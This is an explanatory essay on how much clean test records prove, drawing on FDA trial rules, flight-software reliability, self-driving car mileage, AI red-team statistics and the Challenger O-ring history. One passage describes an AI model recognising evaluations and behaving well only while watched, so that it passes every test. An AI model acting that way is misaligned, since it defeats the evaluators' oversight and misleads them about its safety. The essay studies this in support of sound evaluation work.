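For decades the FDA generally read the law as requiring at least two trials, each convincing on its own. At the usual significance level, a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial in one trial by luck. If two independent trials must both succeed, the chances multiply:

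0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625

The joint false-positive rate is therefore 0.0625%. Out of 10,000 ineffective drugs, 250 would pass one trial and about 6 would pass both.

This calculation fails if the two trials share a flaw. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared bias makes an ineffective drug look good in both. The chance that such a drug passes both trials rises to about 1.06%, 17 times as high. The FDA therefore considers two trials with different designs more persuasive than two identical ones. The calculation also assumes that the company ran only two trials. If it ran three and needed only two to succeed, an ineffective drug would pass 0.18% of the time, about three times as often. The FDA guards against this by considering all the relevant trials, including those that failed.

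The share of approved drugs that are ineffective depends on how many of the tested drugs work, as well as on the false-positive rate of the trials. Suppose that the false-positive rate is 2.5%, that 100 out of 1,000 drugs work, and that each trial detects 90% of those. After a single trial, 90 effective drugs and about 22 ineffective ones would pass, so about one in five of the drugs that passed would be ineffective. Requiring two trials would leave 81 effective drugs and probably no ineffective ones, but 9 more drugs that work would be rejected. If 500 of the 1,000 worked, fewer than 3% of the drugs that passed a single trial would be ineffective, and a second trial would add much less.

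For this reason the FDA may want a level stricter than 2.5% from a single trial when there was little prior reason to expect the drug to work. It may accept a looser level when patients have a fatal disease and no good treatment, because wrongly rejecting a drug would then do more harm. This reasoning applies Rudner's argument to drug regulation. The FDA maintains that the legal standard is the same for every drug and only its application is flexible.

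### One trial or two in 2026

In 1997 Congress loosened the two-trial requirement by allowing the FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" from other sources. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for biological products, announced in *The New England Journal of Medicine* that this would become the default. According to BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026), they agreed that requiring two trials has a strong theoretical basis but called the requirement a "dogma", and argued that evidence about how a drug works in the body can now provide much of the reassurance. The consultant Steven Grossman objected that some drugs he had worked on did very well in a first study and less well in a second.

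Money is one reason to want fewer trials. A single trial for approval can cost between $30 million and $150 million, according to Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard*.

It is less clear whether the announcement changed FDA policy. Makary resigned in May, and Prasad has also left. The FDA published its revised draft in June, and lawyers disagree about whether it changes the default. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) treats one trial plus confirmatory evidence as the new default, while Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) describes it as a routine option that the FDA has not explicitly made the default. Mondaq also reports a letter in which the acting commissioner denied that an earlier article by Makary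 and Prasad had communicated policy, and referred readers to the FDA's guidance database for its policies. The draft is not binding, and the FDA's leadership is changing again. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner will succeed Kyle Diamantas, whose resignation takes effect on 4 December.

Under the draft, a company with one ordinary trial generally needs strong supporting evidence from elsewhere, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. A company without such evidence needs a "highly persuasive" trial, which measures an outcome such as survival and has convincing statistics and little missing data. The early results that justified starting that trial, such as those from phase II, may then also serve as the confirmatory evidence for approval, but they are never enough by themselves. The FDA can still recommend a second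 trial, for instance if the first left out age groups that would take the drug.

Many drugs had already reached the market on one trial. AgencyIQ, a research firm cited in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, found that 66% of the new drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre in 2024 relied on a single trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. He warns that faster access may have weakened the evidence for safety and effectiveness.

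### Approval with a duty to keep testing

Even a well-tested drug can have rare side effects that nobody has seen. For drugs meant for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, the FDA refers companies to an international guideline under which about 1,500 people are expected to have taken the drug before approval. If the drug seriously harmed 1 person in 10,000, there would be an 86% chance that none of those 1,500 had been affected. The FDA can therefore require safety studies after approval, when many more people take the drug.

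Accelerated approval leaves open the bigger question of whether the drug helps patients at all. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases based on their effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a longer or better life. The company still needs substantial evidence that the drug affects the surrogate. In return for earlier sale, it must run further trials to test whether the predicted benefit is real.

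Companies have often been late with those trials. The inspector general of the US health department, in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished trials. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial was past its original completion date.

When trials finish, they often fail to show that patients benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 cancer approvals with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life in only 20 of them. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, so some of the conversions again rested on surrogate endpoints. Of the other 17, 10 were no longer approved and 7 remained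 undecided.

Withdrawal can be slow even after a clear failure. In 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. A large trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the drug kept its approval until 2023. Confirmatory trials can also be slow, because companies have little reason to rush a trial that could end their sales, and patients have little reason to risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

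Many drugs approved on surrogate endpoints never go through accelerated approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a *JAMA* study that found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogate endpoints. Regular approval does not automatically require the company to confirm the benefit.

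### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers can copy several of these methods. A team with twenty ideas for a new safeguard could screen them as Simon screened drugs, by deciding in advance which results would end work on an idea and which would justify a larger test. The team would have an advantage over doctors, because a few thousand extra prompts cost little and hurt nobody if the model is well contained. Researchers have also used randomised trials to test whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory.

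Accelerated approval resembles a limited external deployment in which the developer promises to keep testing. The drug record suggests that the developer should start the follow-up tests before release and agree on a date by which access ends if the results have not arrived. The developer can end access to a model that runs only on its own computers, but not to one whose weights it has published.

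The comparison is weaker when the product changes after testing. The molecule in the pharmacy is the same as the molecule in the trial, and if a company changes the dose or form of the medicine, the FDA wants evidence that the change makes no important difference. The company can often show this by comparing how much of the drug reaches the blood with each version. An AI developer may retrain a model after an evaluation, give it new tools or change its instructions, but has no equivalent test to show that the earlier results still apply.

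A drug also has a label that names a disease, a dose and a group of patients, so researchers can test it on people who resemble its future users. Doctors sometimes prescribe outside the label, but the trial still represents the main use fairly well. A general-purpose AI model has no defined group of users, so evaluators cannot recruit a representative sample of them.

A drug cannot recognise a clinical trial, but patients and doctors can, which is why researchers hide who received the placebo. An AI model's awareness that it is being evaluated can also distort the result, and a larger sample does not correct this. An unsafe model that would pass each of two evaluations 2.5% of the time by luck would pass both 0.0625% of the time. If it can recognise both evaluations and behave well throughout, it will pass both every time.

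## What a clean record can prove in flight software, self-driving cars and red-team tests

Evaluators often see no failures in a test, and the people deciding on release must then judge how much that clean record proves. Even if the trials are independent and resemble real use, a clean record rules out only failures common enough that they would probably have appeared in that many trials. Engineers faced this limit with flight software and self-driving cars before AI developers did.

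### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chance of failure in another. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

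Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the model in the opening example had refused all 500 harmful requests, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been 3/500, or 0.6%. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of refusing all 500. The probability that the rate is below 0.6% also depends on what the evaluators had reason to believe before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

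Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials. A single failure raises it from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer then needs nearly 60% more trials to support the same claim. Hours of flight or miles of driving can serve as trials if failures occur at a steady rate.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators aim for each type of system failure that could cause a fatal crash to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure comes from an overall objective of less than one accident from system failures in 10 million hours. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause an accident, so each is allowed one hundredth of the overall rate.

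By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours for a single failure condition. One aircraft flying without a break would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) justify such a low target in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by pointing out that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Their figures imply that the fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time, so even a perfect record would provide only a thirtieth of the hours needed to demonstrate the target.

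Manufacturers can measure how often many physical parts wear out, but software fails because of design mistakes. Working at NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli examined several ways of measuring software reliability in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

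Engineers can extrapolate from how much the failure rate falls as they find and fix faults, but reaching a very low rate can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure fell to about 0.08% per input after engineers had removed six bugs. On the fitted trend, reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers cannot simply carry over their confidence from before the fix.

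Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the computer follow the majority. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two versions will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each received a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

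Testing can reveal such a connection only when failures are common. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would underestimate the system's failure rate about 300-fold.

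Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a clean test justifies. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To claim an even chance of a million more hours after such a short test, the observer would practically have to believe the claim before the test began. Confidence in the program's developers adds less than one might hope. If a development method had succeeded on all 10 previous projects, and there were no other evidence about it, the probability of success on the next would be 11/12, or about 92%.

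### What aviation relies on besides testing

The aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini discussed gave guidelines on good practice but did not require manufacturers to prove a numerical limit on software errors. Littlewood and Strigini considered the guidelines far too weak for the reliability required. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, written 20 years after the original paper, reports that other people had used their argument to defend the standard. These people argued that if nobody could demonstrate such a limit, regulators were right to certify software without one. Littlewood and Strigini replied that good practice still leaves uncertainty, and that stating it as a probability at least shows when there is little basis for confidence.

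The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised in a circular, FAA (1988), that no single failure should prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. The FAA considered one safety technique seldom adequate and usually expected a combination of two or more. *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), which replaced that circular, treats engineering and operational judgment as the basis for showing that a system complies. It also covers calculated probabilities and development assurance, meaning disciplined methods for finding mistakes while engineers design and build a system.

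The FAA does not require a probability where it sees no credible way to calculate one. Emergency evacuations vary too much for anyone to estimate how likely a failure of some cabin safety equipment is to cause harm, so the FAA instead requires that equipment to have particular design features or pass specific reliability tests.

Littlewood and Strigini recommended simple designs, small changes to systems with a good record, and safety monitors that are as separate as possible from the main controls. They also suggested designing the software's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on almost perfect software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not allow engineers to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had performed. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

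Faster computers have since made long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that this had removed some of the difficulty, but pointed out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the automatic checker detects every wrong answer. AI developers can similarly generate millions of prompts easily, but if an automatic grader misses a kind of harmful answer, a larger test will keep missing it.

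### How many miles a self-driving car needs

A self-driving car has a much easier target than an airliner because human drivers kill people fairly often. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three then gives:

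3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years without a death to rule out a death rate higher than that of human drivers. In 2016 the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance could rule out only a death rate more than about 210 times the human one.

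Demanding a perfect record over 275 million miles would also often fail cars that are safer than the average human driver. A car twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of completing the distance without a death, and one ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. A regulator could reduce these errors by allowing a few deaths in the test, but the test would then have to be longer.

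Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before consumers used the cars. They called for new testing methods and for regulations that could adapt as evidence arrived. Strigini later defended the calculation in an email exchange that appears in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He considered the conclusion correct if accident-free driving is the only evidence. The conclusion also assumes, as he noted, that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, but developers keep updating the software.

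Injuries provide evidence much sooner. American drivers caused about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so the corresponding distance without an injury is only about 3.9 million miles. But a low injury rate does not prove a low death rate, because a car could avoid most minor collisions and still make a rare, fatal mistake at high speed.

### Whether to wait for a safer car

Kalra and David Groves, a colleague at the research organisation RAND, argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars would lead to more deaths. They compared releasing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Earlier release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands.

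One argument for early release is that experience on the road can speed up improvement. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised this possibility, along with the objection that a crash by an unfinished car could anger the public enough to stop the industry. Early release could then lead to more deaths than it prevented. Developers could make a serious crash less likely by starting with few cars and easy roads, but they would collect evidence more slowly.

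Showing that a car is 10% safer is harder. A developer would need about 55 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this at 95% confidence from deaths alone. Human drivers would cause about 600 deaths over that distance and the cars about 540, and over fewer miles the difference could easily be due to chance. The modelling by Kalra and Groves supports releasing a car that is modestly safer, but a regulator cannot use it to establish whether a particular car meets that standard.

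Averages can also hide who bears the risk. Human crash figures include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober driver might be less safe in a self-driving car that is only 10% better than the average human driver. Pedestrians, who did not choose either driver, would benefit if self-driving cars hit fewer people overall, but could still object if the cars were more dangerous in their own neighbourhood.

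### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, gathered evidence by expanding in stages. It first tested its cars with people ready to take over, then opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. By September 2025, its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reported that they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

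The comparison group matters because driving in central San Francisco differs from driving on an empty rural road. Waymo estimates the human crash rate from crash records for the places where it operates and adjusts for where its cars drive within them. The human drivers still include impaired people and people in older vehicles, so the comparison shows the benefit of replacing typical local driving rather than careful driving in a modern car. Waymo's own researchers do much of the analysis, but the company publishes crash data that outsiders can check.

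Critics such as Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, have argued that Waymo has not driven far enough for a firm conclusion about deaths. At the national benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are far more common than deaths.

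Waymo could not have collected this record before release, but it did not need a nationwide release to collect it. In each new area, it could limit the number of cars and the conditions in which they drove, and stop the service if something went wrong. Its record in one city is weaker evidence about a city with heavier snow, or about faster roads, where a mistake is more likely to kill.

### How far a test result should change the odds

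Evaluators of AI models usually want to compare two possible harm rates rather than ask whether harm can ever occur. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strongly a test result should favour one rate over the other. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and a company that sells security testing could benefit from Kaur's preference for skilled attacks over fixed lists of prompts. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and most of it uses decades-old statistical methods.

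The calculation uses likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either to 1 in 1,000 test prompts or to 1 in 2,000, and evaluators see no harmful answers in 520 prompts. The probability of that result is 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 59%, at the higher rate and 0.9995⁵²⁰, or about 77%, at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is:

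0.59/0.77 ≈ 0.77

Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, the odds of the higher rate fall from 1:1 to 0.77:1, which lowers its probability only from 50% to about 44%. A release committee would learn very little from this clean result, even though 520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

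The same test is much more informative about common harms. If a model gives harmful answers at a rate of either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, its chance of getting through 138 prompts without one is about 25% at the higher rate and 50% at the lower. A clean result on 138 prompts therefore doubles the odds that the model has the lower rate. A clean result on all 520 would multiply those odds by about 14.

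The table shows how many clean prompts are needed, by Kaur's calculation, to shift the odds by different amounts. In each row, the safer hypothesis is that the harm rate is half the one shown.

| Higher harm rate | To double the odds of the safer rate | To raise them 10-fold | To raise them 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
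| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to produce any of these shifts when the harm rate is 1 in 100, but too few even to double the odds when it is 1 in 10,000.

How large a test a committee needs depends on its decision threshold. In the earlier example, release required a result about 5.2 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and "safe" means half that, the committee would need about 3,300 prompts with no harmful responses.

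### Why one failure can outweigh a clean record

When harm is rare, a short test will probably be clean under either hypothesis, so a clean result does little to distinguish them. A failure is unlikely under both, but about twice as likely under the one with the higher rate of harm.

Suppose evaluators see exactly one harmful answer in 520 prompts. The probability of this is about 31% if the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 and about 20% if it is 1 in 2,000, a likelihood ratio of 1.54. If the two rates start out equally likely, one failure raises the probability of the higher rate to about 61%, while a clean result lowers it only to about 44%. The difference is far larger for rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, where one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate and a clean result hardly changes them.

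The opposite is true when harm is common. At a rate of 1 in 100, evaluators would expect about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, so seeing only one favours the safer hypothesis by about 7 to 1. Kaur calculates that a clean record and a single failure in a 520-prompt test are equally strong evidence when the harm rate is about 1 in 750. With 100,000 prompts, that rate falls to about 1 in 144,000.

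Researchers often ask instead whether the model can produce a certain harmful answer at all. One reproducible failure is strong evidence that it can, however rare the harm is. Kaur warns against comparing the strength of evidence on whether a model can do something to the strength of evidence on how often it does, because these are different questions.

### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

Kaur's figures assume that the prompts are independent trials. Test writers often make many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others. If prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. With groups of 25, the equivalent is only about 153. The exact loss depends on the test, but a clean record is weaker evidence whenever the prompts resemble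 one another in this way.

Developers can also count the wrong thing, such as failures per prompt when users are exposed to individual responses. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which evaluators sampled five responses to each of 328 held-out prompts. For four prompts, they judged at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a failure rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09% at 95% confidence. Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

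Adding more test prompts will not help if real requests are different from them. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 requests from ordinary users and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The people who wrote the tests wanted to imitate attackers, so this difference is not necessarily a fault. But Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check how accurate the imitation was. Waymo had an easier task because it could collect evidence on the same streets where its cars would carry passengers.

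A skilled attacker can provide more information than a long list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one, so it is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the expert would also break 85% of acceptable models, failure is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model, so a high success rate against unsafe models does not by itself make a red team's failure informative.

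A campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred attempts, because the expert learns from each attempt before making the next. To estimate how often the campaign would catch an unsafe model, evaluators need to try it on a model they know is unsafe. Kaur found that developers often have such models but rarely report the result. Evaluation awareness could make that result too optimistic.

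### Which release claims need evidence from use

The rule of three gives a rough way to check whether testing before release could support a claim by itself:

| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1 harmful answer in 100 prompts | About 300 prompts |
| At most 1 harmful answer in 1,000 prompts | About 3,000 prompts |
| A car causes no more reported injuries than human drivers | About 3.9 million miles |
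| A car causes no more deaths than human drivers | About 275 million miles |
| At most 1 catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | About 3 billion hours |

An AI developer can reach the first two with ordinary tests, as long as the prompts represent the intended use and were not used in training, the grader recognises harmful answers, and the model does not change afterwards. A committee could use such a result to release a customer-service system whose worst likely answer is rude or unhelpful, but not to conclude that a model would never help someone make a biological weapon.

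A limited release can provide evidence about rarer failures. Suppose a chosen group of users sends 10,000 sensitive requests a day. After 30 days without a harmful answer, the developer would have 300,000 trials and an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the rate of harmful answers, provided it would have noticed every failure. If its monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 1 in 50,000. The wider public may include more determined attackers than the chosen group, so the developer should expand access gradually and keep monitoring.

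This approach works when the developer can survive the first failure, learn from it and halt deployment before many more follow. After a crash in one city, a company can withdraw or repair its self-driving cars everywhere, but a developer cannot withdraw or repair every copy of a model whose weights it has published.

Cautious use is also a poor way to learn about a harm so severe that one occurrence is unacceptable. If a model's first failure could help someone start an epidemic, a clean limited release would be weak evidence about such a rare event, and a failed one might reveal the danger only by causing the harm. The developer then needs other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks an ability needed to cause the harm, or that safeguards would still work if the model failed, and has to combine it in a safety case. The developer also has to show that no single mistake could defeat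 all the safeguards.

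## The Challenger launch and a fault studied while flights continued

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known for years that hot gas was damaging the seals in these joints, and they were looking for a better design while the shuttle kept flying. In its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, traced the history of the fault and the decision to launch.

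### The seals and their backup

Each booster was a stack of steel segments that workers joined at the launch site. Each of these "field joints" contained two rubber O-rings, with putty to keep the hot gas away from them. When the motor ignited, the rising pressure was meant to push the primary O-ring into the gap between the metal parts and seal it in a fraction of a second. If the primary O-ring failed, the secondary one was meant to seal the joint.

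In a 1977 test, the gap opened under pressure, though Thiokol had expected it to close. A wider gap could leave the secondary O-ring out of contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol did not think the test proved there was a serious problem, and it kept the design.

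NASA classified parts by what would happen if they failed. In 1980 it put the joint in category 1R, for parts that had a backup but could destroy the shuttle if they failed completely. Further tests persuaded Marshall's managers that the backup, a secondary O-ring, might not work once the joint had opened, so in December 1982 they moved the joint to category 1, for parts with no backup. NASA's rules required the shuttle to survive any single failure of such a part, and in March 1983 senior managers waived the rule for the joint. Several of them told the Rogers Commission that they had still expected the secondary O-ring to work in most cases.

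### Research began and flights continued

Inspectors first found a burnt O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Damage became common from 1984, and each serious finding affected research and flights differently:

| Finding | Research | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| February 1984: erosion in a field joint and in a nozzle joint | NASA asked Thiokol for a formal review of the seals | Managers accepted that some erosion might happen again |
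| January 1985: hot gas passed the primary O-ring in two field joints on the coldest flight so far, at 53°F | Thiokol tested how O-rings behave at different temperatures | Thiokol judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| June 1985: inspectors found that a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed on an April flight | Thiokol set up a task force to find short-term and long-term solutions | Marshall placed a "constraint" on launches, then waived it for every flight |

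In August 1985, managers from Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters. They described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical" and wanted faster work to end the O-ring erosion. They also judged it safe to keep flying if the joints passed a leak test, were clean and squeezed the O-rings tightly enough.

The briefing set no temperature limit, although Thiokol had found in June that cold O-rings were slow to spring back. In flight, the joint had to seal in well under a second. In the tests, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

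Later that month Thiokol sent NASA 43 ideas for changing the field joint. The evidence had been strong enough to start work on a new design, though the Rogers Commission notes that management never formally recommended a redesign or called for the shuttle to stop flying. The redesign work went slowly. In October, Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report with "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the work. He had come to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals, but he told the Commission that he had not said so to the right people.

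### Treating survival as proof of safety

Managers defended the flights by citing a safety margin. Thiokol had calculated that hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and had found in the laboratory that an O-ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. That left a margin of about 5%. The nozzle O-ring that failed in April 1985 lost 0.171 inches. Marshall blamed a leak test too weak to reveal a bad seal and raised the test pressure. Engineers already knew that higher pressure blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the O-rings. The share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12% at the lowest test pressure to 88% at the highest.

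Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, because each flight that survived made the next one seem less risky. In an appendix to the report, he also rejected the idea of a safety margin for damage that the designers had never expected. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the crack shows that the engineers do not understand the bridge, and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three just because it is still standing.

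The flight record was weaker evidence than it looked. A chart in the hearing records on NASA's website shows that 6 of 171 field joints from flights and ground tests had erosion, and that all of them sealed. By the rule of three, 171 joints without a serious leak exclude only failure rates above about 1.8% per joint, or about 10% for a flight with six field joints. Even that limit holds only if the next launch resembles the earlier ones, and Challenger's was 22°F colder than any of them.

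The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a fuller explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), describing a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it, and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. That conclusion became the standard for judging the next case, so accepting slightly worse damage seemed to need only another small exception. Vaughan found that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed the risk was acceptable. The Commission was harsher on the final decision, concluding that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer. If Vaughan is right, more honest managers might not have prevented the accident, because the procedures allowed each exception to justify the next.

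### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would fall far below freezing overnight. That evening they held a teleconference with NASA staff at Marshall and at the launch site. The Rogers Commission reconstructed the discussion from testimony by people on both sides.

The engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. They presented the history of damage and their tests of cold O-rings. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, said that after the 53°F flight, the grease between the O-rings was blackened by hot gas around almost a third of one joint. He compared using a cold O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack, where a sponge would fit easily. When NASA staff asked him to quantify his concern, he said the launch was moving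 "away from goodness" but he had no data to put a number on it.

NASA's managers doubted that cold explained the damage, because hot gas had also passed an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, cited two laboratory tests in which an O-ring had worked at 30°F, though neither used a real joint. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

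Thiokol's staff then left the line to confer for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for delay. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without asking the engineers to vote. They returned to the call and recommended launching. They argued that the evidence about temperature was inconclusive, that the primary O-ring could withstand three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary would seal if the primary did not. NASA had officially stopped relying on the secondary O-ring as a backup in 1982.

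At a normal readiness review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not. Lund said the same: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He had not noticed at the time that the roles had switched.

Nobody could have met that demand. Feynman pointed out at the hearing that only one of the joints failed the next day, so an engineer who claimed to have proved that they would all fail would have been wrong. An uncertain result therefore counted in favour of launching, when under the usual rule it would have counted against. Some AI developers have since adopted precautionary rules that keep the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed.

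The people with final authority over the launch never heard about the argument. Mulloy and his manager thought it was a matter for their own level and had been resolved. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the engineers' recommendation.

### The flights without damage

The Rogers Commission found that the managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged O-rings. Seven flights had damage in the field joints, at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest flight had the most damage, but the warmest had the second most, so the plot formed a rough U with no clear trend. In *Challenger*, a teaching sheet on the case, Cherry asks whether people would have read the plot correctly if the 75°F flight had had one damaged O-ring instead of two.

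A plot of damaged flights shows how bad the damage was when it occurred, but finding out how often it occurs at each temperature also requires counting the flights without damage. Of the 23 flights whose boosters were recovered, 16 had no damage, and all 16 had launched at 66°F or above. The four flights launched below 66°F all had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 0.4%.

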